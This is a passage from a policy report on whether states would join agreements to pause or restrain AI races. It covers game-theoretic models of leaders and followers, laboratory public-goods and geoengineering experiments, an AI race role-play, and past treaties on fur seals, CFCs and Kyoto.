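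The same inequality shows whether a state would stay in the agreement, if p is its chance of winning when it cheats first. Fast detection keeps p low. Aarne and Petrie think inspections could achieve this, but each side would still own large amounts of unrestricted computing power, so the agreement's collapse could start a sudden and dangerous race. Chips that enforce the rules themselves make cheating harder, but a state that found a way around them would have a larger head start because its rival's chips would still be restricted.

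### A pause that preserves the odds

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses to race or pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing causes none. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which can be larger than 1.

If both states do the same thing, the leader wins with probability

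P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the capability gap and σ is the uncertainty about whether and how superintelligence can be built. With a gap of 0.22, the leader's chance is 90% if σ is 0.1 and 75% if σ is 0.2.

A pause here is a temporary halt for safety work, after which one of the two states still wins. If both pause, their chances of winning stay the same, but if only one pauses, the other's chance rises. With σ at 0.1, a leader with a 90% chance of winning could raise it to 98% by racing while the follower pauses, and the follower could raise its chance from 10% to 33% by racing while the leader pauses.

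If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good (C = 2), the formulas give these payoffs.

| | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Leader pauses, follower races | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Leader races, follower pauses | 0.54 | −0.27 |
| Both race | 0.47 | −0.22 |

The leader does better by pausing, whether the follower pauses or races, because if it paused alone it would still have a 67% chance of winning, and would win safely. The follower does better by racing, whatever the leader does. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". The other three outcomes are "Preemption", in which both race, "Safe Harmony", in which both pause, and "Trust", in which each will pause only if it expects the other to.

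The outcome depends on how much damage a catastrophe would do and how large the lead is. The next table again uses W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Leader's chance of winning | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | Above 8.9 |
| 70% | Below 2.6 | 2.6 to 4.9 | – | Above 4.9 |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | – | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

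A larger lead makes the follower harder to bring in. The follower will join a pause only if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1

so the required cost rises with P, the leader's chance of winning. The leader's condition is the same except that it contains the follower's chance instead, so it is easier to meet. With a 90% chance of winning, the leader would join a mutual pause even if a catastrophe cost nothing, because racing would add only 8 points to its odds and carry a 15% risk of spoiling the win.

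A smaller prize makes the follower more willing to join. If W falls from 1 to 0.7 in the bottom row, the cost C at which it joins falls from 3.7 to 2.3. More uncertainty has a similar effect. With the same capability gap and σ at 0.2, the follower joins once C reaches 1.6.

The follower in this model is a free rider. It gets 0.10 from a mutual pause and −0.22 from a mutual race, so it wants the leader to pause but would like to keep racing itself.

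### Keeping the follower in a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long a pause can last when either state might secretly resume development. In the model, the leader is six months ahead. The follower gets about 81% of its early progress from advances that spread from the leader, but these gains disappear as the gap closes. It would therefore need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

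Survival is worth 1 to each state, and full control over what AI makes possible is worth another 4. If both pause or both race, they divide control. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Developing AI reduces a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If each state expects half of the control, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Calculation | Payoff |
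|---|---|---|
| Race while the other pauses | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pause while the other races | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race.

Monitoring can make the pause hold. If inspectors make m findings a month on average, and the other state has w months in which to respond, they catch a cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The other state then restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay if

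m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

At the start, when w is 12 months, a 32% chance of detection is enough to remove the gain from cheating. A state that cheated would then average about 2.5, the same as a state that complied.

Monitoring costs each state 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. Given both limits, the pause holds only while each state has at least 6.89 months to respond.

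The time a cheating follower needs to catch up shrinks because computing power keeps growing during the pause. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months, but one that waits two years needs only 5.74, even though the visible gap between the two states hasn't changed. The pause stops being sustainable after month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the pause could never begin. With a two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme, the pause could last only until month 10.9.

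Gan then assumes that the leader expects more than half of the control. The agreement gives each state the share it would have had in a race, so the follower's payoff falls.

| Leader's expected share | Follower's payoff from the pause | Follower's payoff from a race | Response time needed (months) | Last month the pause holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.50 | 1.00 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| 55% | 2.32 | 0.88 | 8.94 | 10.8 |
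| 60% | 2.14 | 0.76 | 11.15 | 2.9 |

By the same formulas, no pause could begin if the leader expected a more than roughly 62% chance of winning. At 60%, the leader gets 2.86 from the pause and could gain only 0.34 more by cheating successfully, while the follower could gain 1.06. The state that expects to lose is again harder to keep in the pause, although it would also suffer from a race.

Greater danger doesn't always strengthen the agreement. Gan also runs the model with the risks from his simulation of AI development, where a race leads to catastrophe 80% of the time and a three-year pause does so 2.3% of the time. Early in such a pause, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart such a dangerous race, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the danger enough to make the leader's threat to restart the race credible, and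 the pause can then hold until month 10.4.

### If the agreement erased the lead

The leader in Gan's model never has a reason to refuse a pause, because it would keep the same share of control in a safer world and at a lower cost. Both states always prefer the pause to the race, before counting the cost of monitoring, so the model contains no expected winner. The leader in Aarne and Petrie's model has more to lose because their agreement makes the two sides equal.

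The following calculation is this report's own. It keeps Gan's numbers but supposes that the agreement divides control equally, and it leaves out monitoring costs. The leader then gets 2.5 from the agreement, whatever it would have won in a race. If it expects a share χ of control from a race that carries a risk p of catastrophe, racing pays

(1 − p)(1 + 4χ) − 0.8

If the risk is 40%, the leader's payoff from refusing the agreement is 2.4χ − 0.2, where χ is the share of control it expects. This is at most 2.2, so even a leader certain of total control would join. If the risk is 20%, the payoff is 3.2χ, and the leader refuses if it expects more than 78% of the control.

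| Risk of catastrophe in a race | The leader refuses equal shares if it expects |
|---|---|
| 40% | Never refuses |
| 30% | More than 93% |
| 20% | More than 78% |
| 10% | More than 67% |

At 10%, a race is no more dangerous than a pause. The agreement still has some appeal because it saves the leader 0.6 in development costs.

The leader may also need only a little more than half of the control under an agreement. If it expects a race to give it 80% of the control with a 20% risk, racing is worth 2.56 to it, the same as a 52% share under the agreement.

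Equal shares also make the follower less tempted to cheat. Suppose the leader expects 60% and a race carries a 40% risk, as in the last row of Gan's results. With equal shares and monitoring costs included, the pause could last until about month 17 instead of month 2.9. Before monitoring costs, the leader would get 2.5 instead of 2.86, which is still twice what it could expect from a race. A leader that insists on keeping its full advantage may therefore get an agreement that soon fails.

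The same change affects Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a leader with a 90% chance of winning always prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race if the pause preserves those odds. If the pause instead gave both states even odds, the leader would prefer the race whenever the harm from a catastrophe was less than about 1.8 times the value of a safe win.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a leader that gives up its advantage without a treaty. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm moves ahead of safety research. In the cooperative outcome, the follower races until it catches up, and the leader may slow down or stop to let it. The two firms then advance together at the speed of safety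 research. If safety research is too far behind, the leader keeps racing because it would have to wait too long, so cooperation depends mainly on the leader.

In the simplest version of the model, the risk is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain cooperation from an even start. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing by both is no longer stable. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Between the limits, either cooperation or permanent racing is possible, and this range is wider when a rival's progress lowers profits more.

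### Whether shared danger stops a race

In all of these models, a large enough risk can make restraint worthwhile. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a risk shared equally by both sides does not have this effect once a race is under way.

Suppose two states are close to deploying AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. AGI is worth 20 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other, deployment costs 10, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. If it isn't safe, both states lose 100. The first state's expected payoff is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −14, and the other's is −20. Each state would therefore rather deploy first, even though its expected payoff from doing so is negative. Tan calls such situations the "suicide region". If both states would lose 1,000 instead of 100, the expected payoffs would be −194 and −200, and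 the advantage of going first would still be 6.

A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry. For example, it might believe that its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, deploying first would also reduce the state's expected loss by 10. This extra incentive grows with the size of the loss, so the states most worried about AI could be among the most eager to race.

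The argument depends on leaving out the possibility that neither state deploys, which would give each a payoff of 0. Tan defends this omission by treating the rival's acceleration as a given. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider states that choose before the race begins. As Tan summarises their result, cooperation can be stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan's model is therefore better evidence against unilateral restraint than against a treaty that restrains both states.

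It also supports sharing the benefits. In the example, giving the second state a fifth of AGI's value would make going first slightly worse than going second. Tan recommends combining such sharing with verification. With verification alone, a follower that can see its rival about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system first, in self-defence.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same two economists, reaches a more hopeful result, that the shared danger does limit the race if each firm can see when its rival stops. Once its rival has stopped, a firm continues only while the proportional rise in its profits exceeds the risk. If another month would raise all its future profits by 3% but carry a 4% risk of ending them, it stops. The rival can predict this, so it knows that stopping first will make the other firm stop too.

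If the firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. Racing to disaster is the only stable outcome if each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be irrational and never stop. Detecting a stop faster can do harm at first, because a firm may prefer to wait for its rival to stop before stopping itself.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They reason that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could provoke a preemptive attack, end in a loss of control, or give a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

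Suppose each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Because both gain so much from restraint, an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly argue in *Against racing to AGI* that advocates of racing may overestimate its benefits, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

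This reading assumes that both states prefer mutual restraint, but an expected winner by definition prefers to race. A leader that valued a race at 12 instead of 1 would race even if it trusted the follower. Katzke and Futerman object that such a leader has misjudged the race. They point out that AI would give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when developers would be most likely to lose control of it.

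If large prizes and large risks tend to go together, a larger prize need not make states less willing to sign an agreement. In Aarne and Petrie's model, raising the value of winning from 1.5 to 2 while keeping the risk at 10% lowers the highest chance of winning at which a state signs from 74% to 56%. If the risk also rises to 40%, that threshold rises to 83%. Governments that expect the prize but not the danger would still refuse to sign.

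### Chosen numbers and missing states

None of these models shows how likely an agreement is. Gan says that there is no evidence to guide his values for survival and control, and Roussel and colleagues take their 15% risk from surveys of researchers. Such choices can change the result. In the equal-shares calculation, lowering the risk from 40% to 20% can make a willing leader refuse. Other evidence is needed to establish what governments believe about the risk.

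In the models, both states also agree on the odds of winning. If each expected to win, each might refuse equal shares. They might also reject an agreement to preserve each side's share, because they would disagree about what those shares were.

States may not reach an agreement even when one is possible. In Gan's model, a mutual race is also stable whenever a pause is. He also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, and the risk that it exposes a leader's secrets could make the leader harder to satisfy than the follower after all.

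Models with more than two states are even rarer. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) again has the United States and China as its two main players. Roussel and colleagues leave a larger game to future work, but expect that more competitors would make a pause harder to justify. Tan expects the shared loss from a catastrophe to cancel out for any number of players, but doesn't develop a model with more than two. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh extend their main argument about stopping to any number of firms. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race among more than two companies, but only the winner can suffer a setback from unsafe development.

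No published model appears to have three or more states deciding whether to join an AI agreement, although one may have gone unnoticed. The tests of internal and external stability therefore have no direct counterpart for AI. A third state could matter a great deal, because an outsider that was six months behind, like Gan's follower, would overtake two paused signatories after about a year. The signatories would have to bring it into the agreement, slow it down or end their own pause before then, and this would give each of them less reason to sign.

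## What laboratory experiments show about unequal players

In the models, players work out where their interests lie and act accordingly. Experimenters can test whether people do the same by setting the payoffs and having them play for real money. Most experiments use a version of the public goods game, in which each player divides money between a private account and a common pool that benefits the whole group. In a few, players want opposite outcomes, which is closer to the position of a state that expects to gain from advanced AI.

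### Joining a coalition

According to the two-stage model, few countries will join a treaty that makes its members take full account of one another's benefits. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* reports that in the laboratory, too, only a few players formed a coalition on those terms.

Another experiment fits the theory less well. In *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty*, players contributed more when they could form a coalition, and coalitions grew when the public good was worth more. But Barrett's limit of three signatories doesn't depend on how valuable restraint is. The players seem to have weighed the benefit more heavily than the temptation to leave.

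Unequal players also have to divide what a coalition gains. In *Coalition Stability in Public Goods Provision*, McGinty, Milam and Gelves (2012) tested an "optimal" rule for allocating these gains in a laboratory experiment. A fixed rule spares players the bargaining that governments would have to do.

### Unequal benefits and unequal abilities

Countries can differ in how much they gain from restraint, or in how much their own restraint achieves. Kölle (2015) studied these two differences separately in *Heterogeneity and cooperation*. In the experiment, 138 students in Cologne played in groups of three, and each received 20 tokens a round. In the ordinary groups, each token put in the common pool paid 0.5 to every member, so giving a token cost its owner a net 0.5 but earned the group 1.5.

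The other groups each had one special member. In some groups, this member valued the pool more and received 1.5 for every token anyone gave. In the rest, the special member was more capable, so each token they gave paid every member 1.5. Either way, the special member made money by giving, whatever the others did. After ten rounds, players could also fine one another, paying one token to take three from someone else.

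The table shows the average contribution per round, out of 20 tokens.

| Group | Ordinary members | Special member | Whole group | Whole group, with fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 9.5 | – | 9.5 | 16.5 |
| One values the pool more | 6.4 | 15.9 | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| One is more capable | 12.6 | 16.2 | 13.8 | 18.9 |

Before fines became possible, ordinary members gave twice as much alongside a capable member as alongside one who valued the pool more. In both cases they would have earned most by giving nothing, so narrow self-interest can't explain the difference. It probably arose from how earnings were distributed. A member who valued the pool more earned about 47 tokens a round, compared with 28 for each of the others. In groups with a capable member, earnings were nearly equal, at 41 and 44.

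Ordinary members apparently held back when their sacrifice mainly enriched someone already ahead. This resembles the concern with relative gains that Grieco attributed to states. Powell traced that concern to the danger of coercion, but no player could coerce another in these ten rounds. Some resistance to an unequal deal may therefore remain even when the deal threatens nobody's security.

The members who valued the pool more also gave up potential earnings. They would have earned the most by giving all 20 tokens, but they cut their contributions when the others gave little. A state that gains a great deal from an agreement might likewise refuse to bear its burdens alone, even if it would be better off doing so.

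Before players could fine one another, unequal benefits didn't reduce the total that groups gave, because the keen member made up for the others. Once fines were allowed, they raised contributions much less in groups with unequal benefits. *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements* (Otten, Buskens and colleagues, 2020) reports a more optimistic result. The researchers asked participants how much each person ought to give when benefits are unequal, then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed. Groups cooperated despite the disagreements, in a game that also allowed punishment.

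### Avoiding a shared catastrophe

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues had 240 students in Magdeburg play a game in groups of six. Each student started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund fell short of €120, everyone in the group had a 50% chance of losing whatever they had left.

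A computer made the first three payments. In the equal groups, it took €2 a round from each player. In the unequal groups, it took €4 a round from three players, leaving them "poor" with €28, and nothing from the other three, who stayed "rich" with €40. In half of the groups, players could also make non-binding announcements of how much they planned to pay.

| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
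|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The payoffs help explain why the unequal groups struggled. If everybody paid €2 in each remaining round, the group would reach the target. A rich player would then keep €26, compared with an expected €20 if nobody paid. A poor player would keep €14, the same as the expected amount if nobody paid. Equal payments therefore gave the poor no reason to take part, so the rich had to pay more to give them one.

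Rich players in successful groups paid an average of €3.17 in the first round they controlled, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. Poor players were also more likely than rich players to think that the rich should pay more (90% compared with 62%).

Only ten groups played each version, so the gap between five successes and two could be luck. If inequality made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 17% of the time.

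*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) provides much stronger evidence, from more than 1,600 participants. Every round, players received coins to divide between private use and a common pool. In the two-player games, each pair received 48 coins, split either 24 and 24 or 36 and 12. Players could also differ in how much their contributions achieved.

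The effect of inequality depended on how the pool paid out. When every contribution added to the reward, pairs gained the most if the richer player was also more productive. When the pool paid each player a fixed reward of 20 only if contributions reached a threshold, pairs with unequal wealth succeeded less often, whoever was more productive. Differences in productivity alone did little harm. Unequal groups of four were still doing badly in the last rounds.

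Wang and colleagues think that unequal players disagree about which way of reaching the threshold is fair. Suppose that two equally productive players have 36 and 12 coins, and each receives 20 more if they contribute 24 between them. If each gives 12, the richer player ends the round with 44 and the poorer with 20. If each gives half of what they have, they end with 38 and 26. Both players end up with more than they started with under either arrangement, but the richer player gains 8 from the first and only 2 from the second.

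A leader and a follower in AI could have a similar dispute. An agreement might cap both at the same level or preserve the leader's advantage, and each side can call its preferred version fair. If they must reach a minimum level of restraint to avoid disaster, this dispute could prevent an agreement that both would prefer to a race.

Uncertainty about the threshold is a further obstacle. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that its effect on players was sharpest around the critical level of uncertainty that theory predicts.

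*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* tests whether a warning can restore cooperation when the threshold for disaster is uncertain. The experiment put 240 participants in groups of six. Each participant had $40 and would lose 90% of whatever they had left if their group's contributions fell short of the threshold. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 cooperated more than groups that faced a wide range of possible values. A warning that narrowed the range to within 10% of the true value helped, though not reliably, and one that narrowed it to within 30% didn't help. Researchers are far from locating a danger threshold for AI that precisely.

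### Players who want opposite outcomes

In all the games described so far, each player gained when the others contributed. In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020) built a game in which players wanted different amounts of the same thing. They recruited 144 students in Bologna and put them in teams of two, because pairs tend to decide more rationally than individuals and because national choices are also collective. The researchers called the activity "production" in the instructions and never mentioned the climate.

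In the main part of the experiment, the production of six teams was added into one total. Two teams wanted a total of 2, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. Each team began every round with 150 points. It lost 4 points for each unit it produced and 10 for each unit by which the total missed its preferred level. A total of 6 gave the six teams their highest combined score.

A team that wants 10 resembles a state that expects to gain from advanced AI, since it benefits if everyone goes further than most of the others would like. No team could hold it back in the first version of the game, but in the second, any team could also produce negative amounts to cancel what others had produced. The first column of the table is calculated from the payoff rules, assuming the two middle teams do all the producing. The other two columns show what teams earned on average.

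| Level a team wants | Payoff if the total is 6 | Payoff when nobody can push back | Payoff when anyone can push back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 70 | 33 |
| 6 | 138 | 109 | 67 |
| 10 | 110 | 115 | 23 |
| All teams, as a share of the best possible | 100% | 82% | 34% |

When nobody could push back, the total averaged 9.8, very close to what the keenest teams wanted and to the theoretical prediction. The keenest teams did slightly better than they would have under a limit of 6, so they had a small reason to refuse one.

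When teams could cancel one another's production, the average total fell to 5.97, almost exactly the best level of 6, but totals varied widely between rounds. The total was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds, at or below zero in about 23%, and at 15 or above in about 16%. Teams earned half the payoff that theory had predicted. They were expected to waste a great deal of effort on cancelling but still settle at 6, for 67% of the best possible payoff.

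Abatayo and colleagues suggest that a wish to avoid escalation kept teams from making the extreme choices that theory prescribed. This restraint made everyone harder to predict, and the resulting swings caused losses twice as large as those from wasted effort. The losses shrank with experience but never disappeared, and they were much smaller when only two teams played.

These results support part of the argument that the power to push back favours cooperation. A team that wanted 10 would have lost 5 points a round by accepting a limit of 6 in the first version, but would have gained 87 by accepting one in the second. However, the teams could not negotiate a limit, so the experiment did not test Ansink and Weikard's prediction that players with opposed preferences would reach an agreement.

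In *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023) tested another 192 participants and let teams in the same game pay one another. A team could offer a rival points for a particular level of production, and the payment went through automatically if the rival complied.

Suppose one team wants 2 and another wants 10. With no deal, the second team produces 10, so the first gets 70 and the second gets 110. If the second team produced only 2, the first would get 150 and the second 62. Both would therefore be better off if the first team paid the second between 48 and 80 to produce only 2.

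Teams often failed to agree on a payment. In one version, Ghidoni and colleagues simplified the bargaining by allowing offers of only 34 or 70 points in return for cutting production to 2 or 6. Teams still made payments only 48% of the time when there were two teams and 28% of the time when there were six. Many offers were bad for one side. For example, accepting 34 points to cut production to 2 would leave the team that wants to produce 10 with 96 points instead of 110. Teams also turned down some offers that would have benefited them. Even so, the simplified version worked better than one in which any team could offer almost anything to any other.

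In the models of side payments, countries reach a deal whenever the gains are large enough. In the laboratory, the teams missed many deals even though they knew one another's payoffs and could rely on every promise. Governments bargaining with an expected winner would have neither advantage.

Payments worked better in the experiments reported in *Financial incentives to poor countries promote net emissions reductions* (Dong et al., 2021). They raised both emissions cuts and total welfare, although nothing bound the players to cooperate. Players representing developing countries made most of the cuts, while players representing developed countries mainly paid for them. The results may differ because a rich player who pays a poor one to cut emissions is helping it do something that benefits both. The Bologna teams had to pay an opponent to give up what it wanted, as worried states would have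 to do with an expected winner.

### Students playing for small sums

The contest in Bologna cost a team that wanted 10 about 92 points, or 46 cents, a round. Participants earned around €20 for two hours. They had no voters, companies or generals to answer to, and no rival could use a victory to dominate them afterwards.

The experimenters also told each team what its goals were. These games can show how people act once they expect to gain, but not whether a government expects to gain from AI or how it would weigh military supremacy against a risk of extinction. Losing €20 is a poor stand-in for either. Ghidoni and colleagues found that low stakes did little to explain the missed deals, but no laboratory experiment can have stakes close to those of an AI race.

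Governments could do better than the students because diplomats can negotiate for years. The Bologna teams couldn't talk to their rivals, and in Magdeburg even non-binding pledges tripled the number of unequal groups that succeeded. Governments could also do worse, because the students knew the rules and usually everyone's payoffs. Tavoni and colleagues warn that controlling real emissions is far more complex than reaching a known target. The problems most likely to carry over are those that larger sums wouldn't obviously solve, such as disputes about fair shares and uncertainty about what rivals will do.

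### Playing out an AI race

Role-play exercises are less controlled than laboratory experiments, but their setting is more realistic. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments, such as the United States and China, and as AI companies, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of the exercise's three lead facilitators from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

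Players usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc. In many games, the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Players found it hard to trust one another even after agreeing to slow down, and they often deceived their partners. Theft of models or the methods behind them was among the most common events.

Most of the two-player models give the loser of a race a low payoff and leave out what it might do before losing. In the role-plays, the side that was behind often acted before the race was over. A leader that expects to win may therefore overestimate the value of racing, as Katzke and Futerman argue, because the follower might attack first.

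The facilitators came to believe that an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical to a good outcome. They also grew more accepting of a Chinese victory, especially if such an agreement protected Western states. The guarantee would act as a side payment to the follower, which would have less to fear from coming second. The leader would give up little unless it wanted to dominate its rival.

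These are facilitators' recollections, without a comparison group, and one purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The players also brought their own politics. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, even American players found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. The players' choices may therefore reflect their own views of AI as much as those of the governments they were playing.

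## How past treaties dealt with reluctant winners

Governments have had to win over reluctant states in negotiations about sealskins, refrigerants, carbon emissions, genetically modified crops and seabed minerals. In each case, some state stood to gain from an activity that a treaty would restrain. The gains were far smaller than those from winning an AI race, but far larger than the few euros at stake in laboratory experiments. The treaty texts also record what the other states conceded.

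### Paying sealers in skins

In the early twentieth century, most of the few islands where North Pacific fur seals breed belonged to the United States or Russia. Hunters from Canada and Japan caught the seals in the open sea, killing many females and losing many carcasses. The United States and Russia wanted to stop this "pelagic sealing". But Canada had no breeding islands, so a ban would have ended its part in the trade, and Japan had only a small herd of its own.

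The first attempt at a ban gave one reluctant state a veto. The United States, Russia and Japan signed the *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter* (1897), but it could take effect only if Britain, which conducted Canada's foreign relations, also joined. Britain disapproved, and the convention never came into force.

Fourteen years later, all four governments agreed to the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals* (1911). The United States and Russia each promised Canada and Japan 15% apiece of the skins taken on their islands. Japan promised 10% of its smaller harvest to each of the other three. In a year when the United States took 20,000 skins, it would keep 14,000 and give 3,000 each to Canada and Japan, which had given up the hunt.

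The negotiators also guarded against an owner promising a share and then stopping its harvest. The United States guaranteed Canada and Japan at least 1,000 skins each per year, which raised their share whenever the harvest fell below about 6,700. If the United States stopped harvesting, it owed each of them $10,000 a year instead, unless its herd had fallen below 100,000. Russia and Japan could suspend their harvests during the first five years, but in the last ten they had to take at least 5% of their herds annually, within limits that protected young males.

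The United States paid Britain and Japan an advance of $200,000 each when the treaty took effect, and recovered the money by keeping some of the skins it would later have owed them. Canada and Japan therefore had more than a promise of future payment when they stopped hunting.

A state that kept hunting seals at sea would also have lost customers, because the four governments closed their ports to pelagic sealers and banned imports of uncertified skins. Britain was one of the four, and the treaty valued skins at their London price, which suggests how important the London market was.

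After 15 years, any one of the four could end the whole treaty by giving 12 months' notice. Economists who model climate treaties often assume that the agreement collapses if one country leaves, and the negotiators wrote that rule into this treaty. Japan eventually gave notice, and the treaty ended on 23 October 1941, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium of treaties. By then the American herd had grown several times over. After the war, the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals* again banned hunting at sea.

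Payment may not be the only reason the 1911 negotiations succeeded after those of 1897, which offered none, had failed. By 1911 the herds and Canada's sealing fleet had both shrunk, so Canada had less to give up. The payments were also unusually easy to finance, because the end of hunting at sea let the herds recover and left more skins for everyone.

### Refrigerators and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. China and India used little of them but expected to need far more as their people bought refrigerators. They wanted to keep the ozone layer but objected to paying for more expensive substitutes when rich countries had done nearly all of the damage. This made them closer to free riders than to expected winners, although their growing use of CFCs could eventually have undone everyone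 else's cuts.

The original Montreal Protocol already included a concession for developing countries and a penalty for countries that stayed out. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year could postpone their cuts by ten years. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members a year after the protocol took effect, and restrictions on exports and on products containing CFCs were to follow.

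China and India still had not joined. At a meeting in London in June 1990, the members added a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to substitutes. The fund had $160 million for its first three years and could grow by another $80 million if more countries joined, an increase meant mainly for China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had joined.

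The order of events suggests that the money mattered, since the trade rules had been in the treaty from the beginning. But the ban on imports from non-members began only in 1990, at about the same time as the members offered the money, so nobody can say with confidence what the ban or the money would have achieved alone.

China and India could not block the Montreal Protocol, because it needed ratification only by 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled, and the rich countries could reach that figure without them. The United States also had good reason to act. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits of controls to Americans would be many times the cost, even if no other country took part. China and India could therefore ask for the cost of switching, but they couldn't threaten to prevent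 a treaty.

The price in lost content was a delay. Developing countries had to stop using CFCs by 2010, fourteen years after the rich ones.

### Russia's spare allowances

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrialised countries. Russia sold oil and gas to countries that would have to burn less of these fuels, and some Russians thought warming would benefit their cold country. At a conference in Moscow in 2003, President Putin joked that Russians would spend less on fur coats and mentioned forecasts of larger grain harvests, though he also spoke of droughts and floods.

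The Kyoto Protocol's rules for entry into force gave a hesitant Russia the power to block it. At least 55 countries had to ratify, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1% and Russia for 17.4%. The protocol could take effect without Russia as long as the United States meant to join. After President Bush rejected it in 2001, the other industrialised countries needed Russia to reach the threshold because they accounted for only 46.5%.

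Russia's target under the Kyoto Protocol already favoured it. Russia could emit as much each year from 2008 to 2012 as it had in 1990, although its emissions had fallen by about a third when the Soviet economy collapsed. Parson and Zeckhauser point out in *Cooperation in the Unbalanced Commons* (1995) that unequal countries can defend several ways of dividing a burden as fair. Using 1990 as the baseline was one such way, and it gave Russia a large surplus of allowances to sell. In 2001 the other countries also raised the credit Russia could claim for its managed forests from 17.6 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year.

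The European Union also offered Russia a benefit outside climate policy. In May 2004 it concluded its talks with Russia on the terms for joining the World Trade Organization (WTO), and Putin said at the time that this would speed up ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. Russia ratified in November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. Russia didn't join the WTO until 2012.

Russia's ratification of the Kyoto Protocol is the usual example of issue linkage in climate diplomacy, but the evidence that the linkage was decisive is mainly the timing and a remark by Putin. Ratification required no effort from Russia and gave it emission allowances to sell, so a small inducement may have been enough.

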